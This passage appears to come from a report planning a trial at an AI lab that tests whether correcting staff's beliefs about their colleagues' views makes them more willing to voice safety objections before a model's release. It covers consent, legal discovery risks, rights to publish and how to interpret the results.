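The lab could reduce leakage by assigning whole departments. But with departments of 100 people, each group would need nearly 4,700 people even if the correlation within departments were only 0.02. In this example, assigning departments would take about as many people as allowing for leakage. Hemming and Taljaard recommend assigning the smallest practical unit, and point out that allowing for leakage often takes fewer extra people than assigning larger units.

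Presenting the figure aloud in team meetings would spread it less beyond those teams than a forwardable email, and would do more to make it common knowledge within them. The lab shouldn't ask staff to keep the figure secret, because that would undermine a campaign to get them to speak up. At follow-up, it can ask the comparison teams whether they had heard the figure.

### Consent, lawyers and unwelcome results

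Assigning whole teams doesn't remove the need for each person's consent, as Hemming and Taljaard stress. Consent is awkward when the researcher is working with the participants' employer. Staff should be able to skip the survey without their manager finding out. They should also know beforehand that the lab will run occasional exercises and compare messages, though they don't need to know which message is the correction. At Sandoz/Novartis, a university ethics board approved the trial, and the managers who got the advice could opt out. The analysis excluded meeting records from Germany and Austria, partly because of agreements with employee representatives. A lab with European offices may face similar limits.

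Lawyers may be harder to satisfy than ethics boards. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. A survey showing that 70% of staff had doubts before a model's release would be very useful to someone suing over harm from that model, so the lab's lawyers may advise against running one. They might be able to keep a survey confidential by running it themselves, but the result is unlikely to stay confidential once the lab publishes it to staff.

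Asking whether people would welcome an objection would be safer than asking whether a particular model is dangerous. The survey firm could also delete individual answers on a date fixed in advance, though a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant records. Staff should know before they write any comments that their answers might not be deleted.

In its October filing for a public share sale, Anthropic warned that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel the company wasn't living up to its safety values, Nolan reports. A survey that measured such feelings could interest shareholders, so lawyers may want to read the results before staff see them.

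The outside researchers need a contract that lets them publish whatever they find by a fixed date. The lab could check the draft for trade secrets but not block it or change the main outcome. Without that right, a null result would probably go unpublished, and other labs would continue to base their plans on the successes. A null result is also more useful when others can combine it with their own results.

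### Reading the result

"Replies" in this table means reasoned answers that arrive before the decision.

| What changed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about colleagues didn't change | Staff missed the message or didn't believe it | Ask a sample which it was, then retest with a different sender, figure or setting |
| Beliefs changed, behaviour didn't | The mistaken belief wasn't what kept people quiet, or the trial was too small | If the trial was large enough, stop sending corrections and work on the other causes, such as fear of managers |
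| Both changed, but management didn't reply | The correction worked, and people took a risk for nothing | Answer the open concerns and give someone the power to delay a release before showing the figure to the comparison teams |
| Beliefs, behaviour and replies all changed | The correction probably helped | Extend it to all teams, check how those who spoke fare over the next year, and repeat the trial at another lab |

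The second row is the easiest to misread. With 2,000 staff in teams of ten, and no adjustment for the baseline, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.02, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. That range includes effects as large as most published ones, so a lab with this result could not conclude that corrections don't work there.

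In the third row, the comparison will probably show no difference in replies even if management improves, because the same managers answer both groups. The lab should also check whether the replies met an acceptable standard.

The results may also fit none of these rows. For example, staff might raise more concerns even though their estimates of their colleagues' views haven't changed. The students in Schroeder and Prentice's study may have changed in this way, by caring less about the norm without seeing it differently. Before dismissing such a result as chance, the researchers should check whether people in the correction teams now expect a milder reaction when they object.
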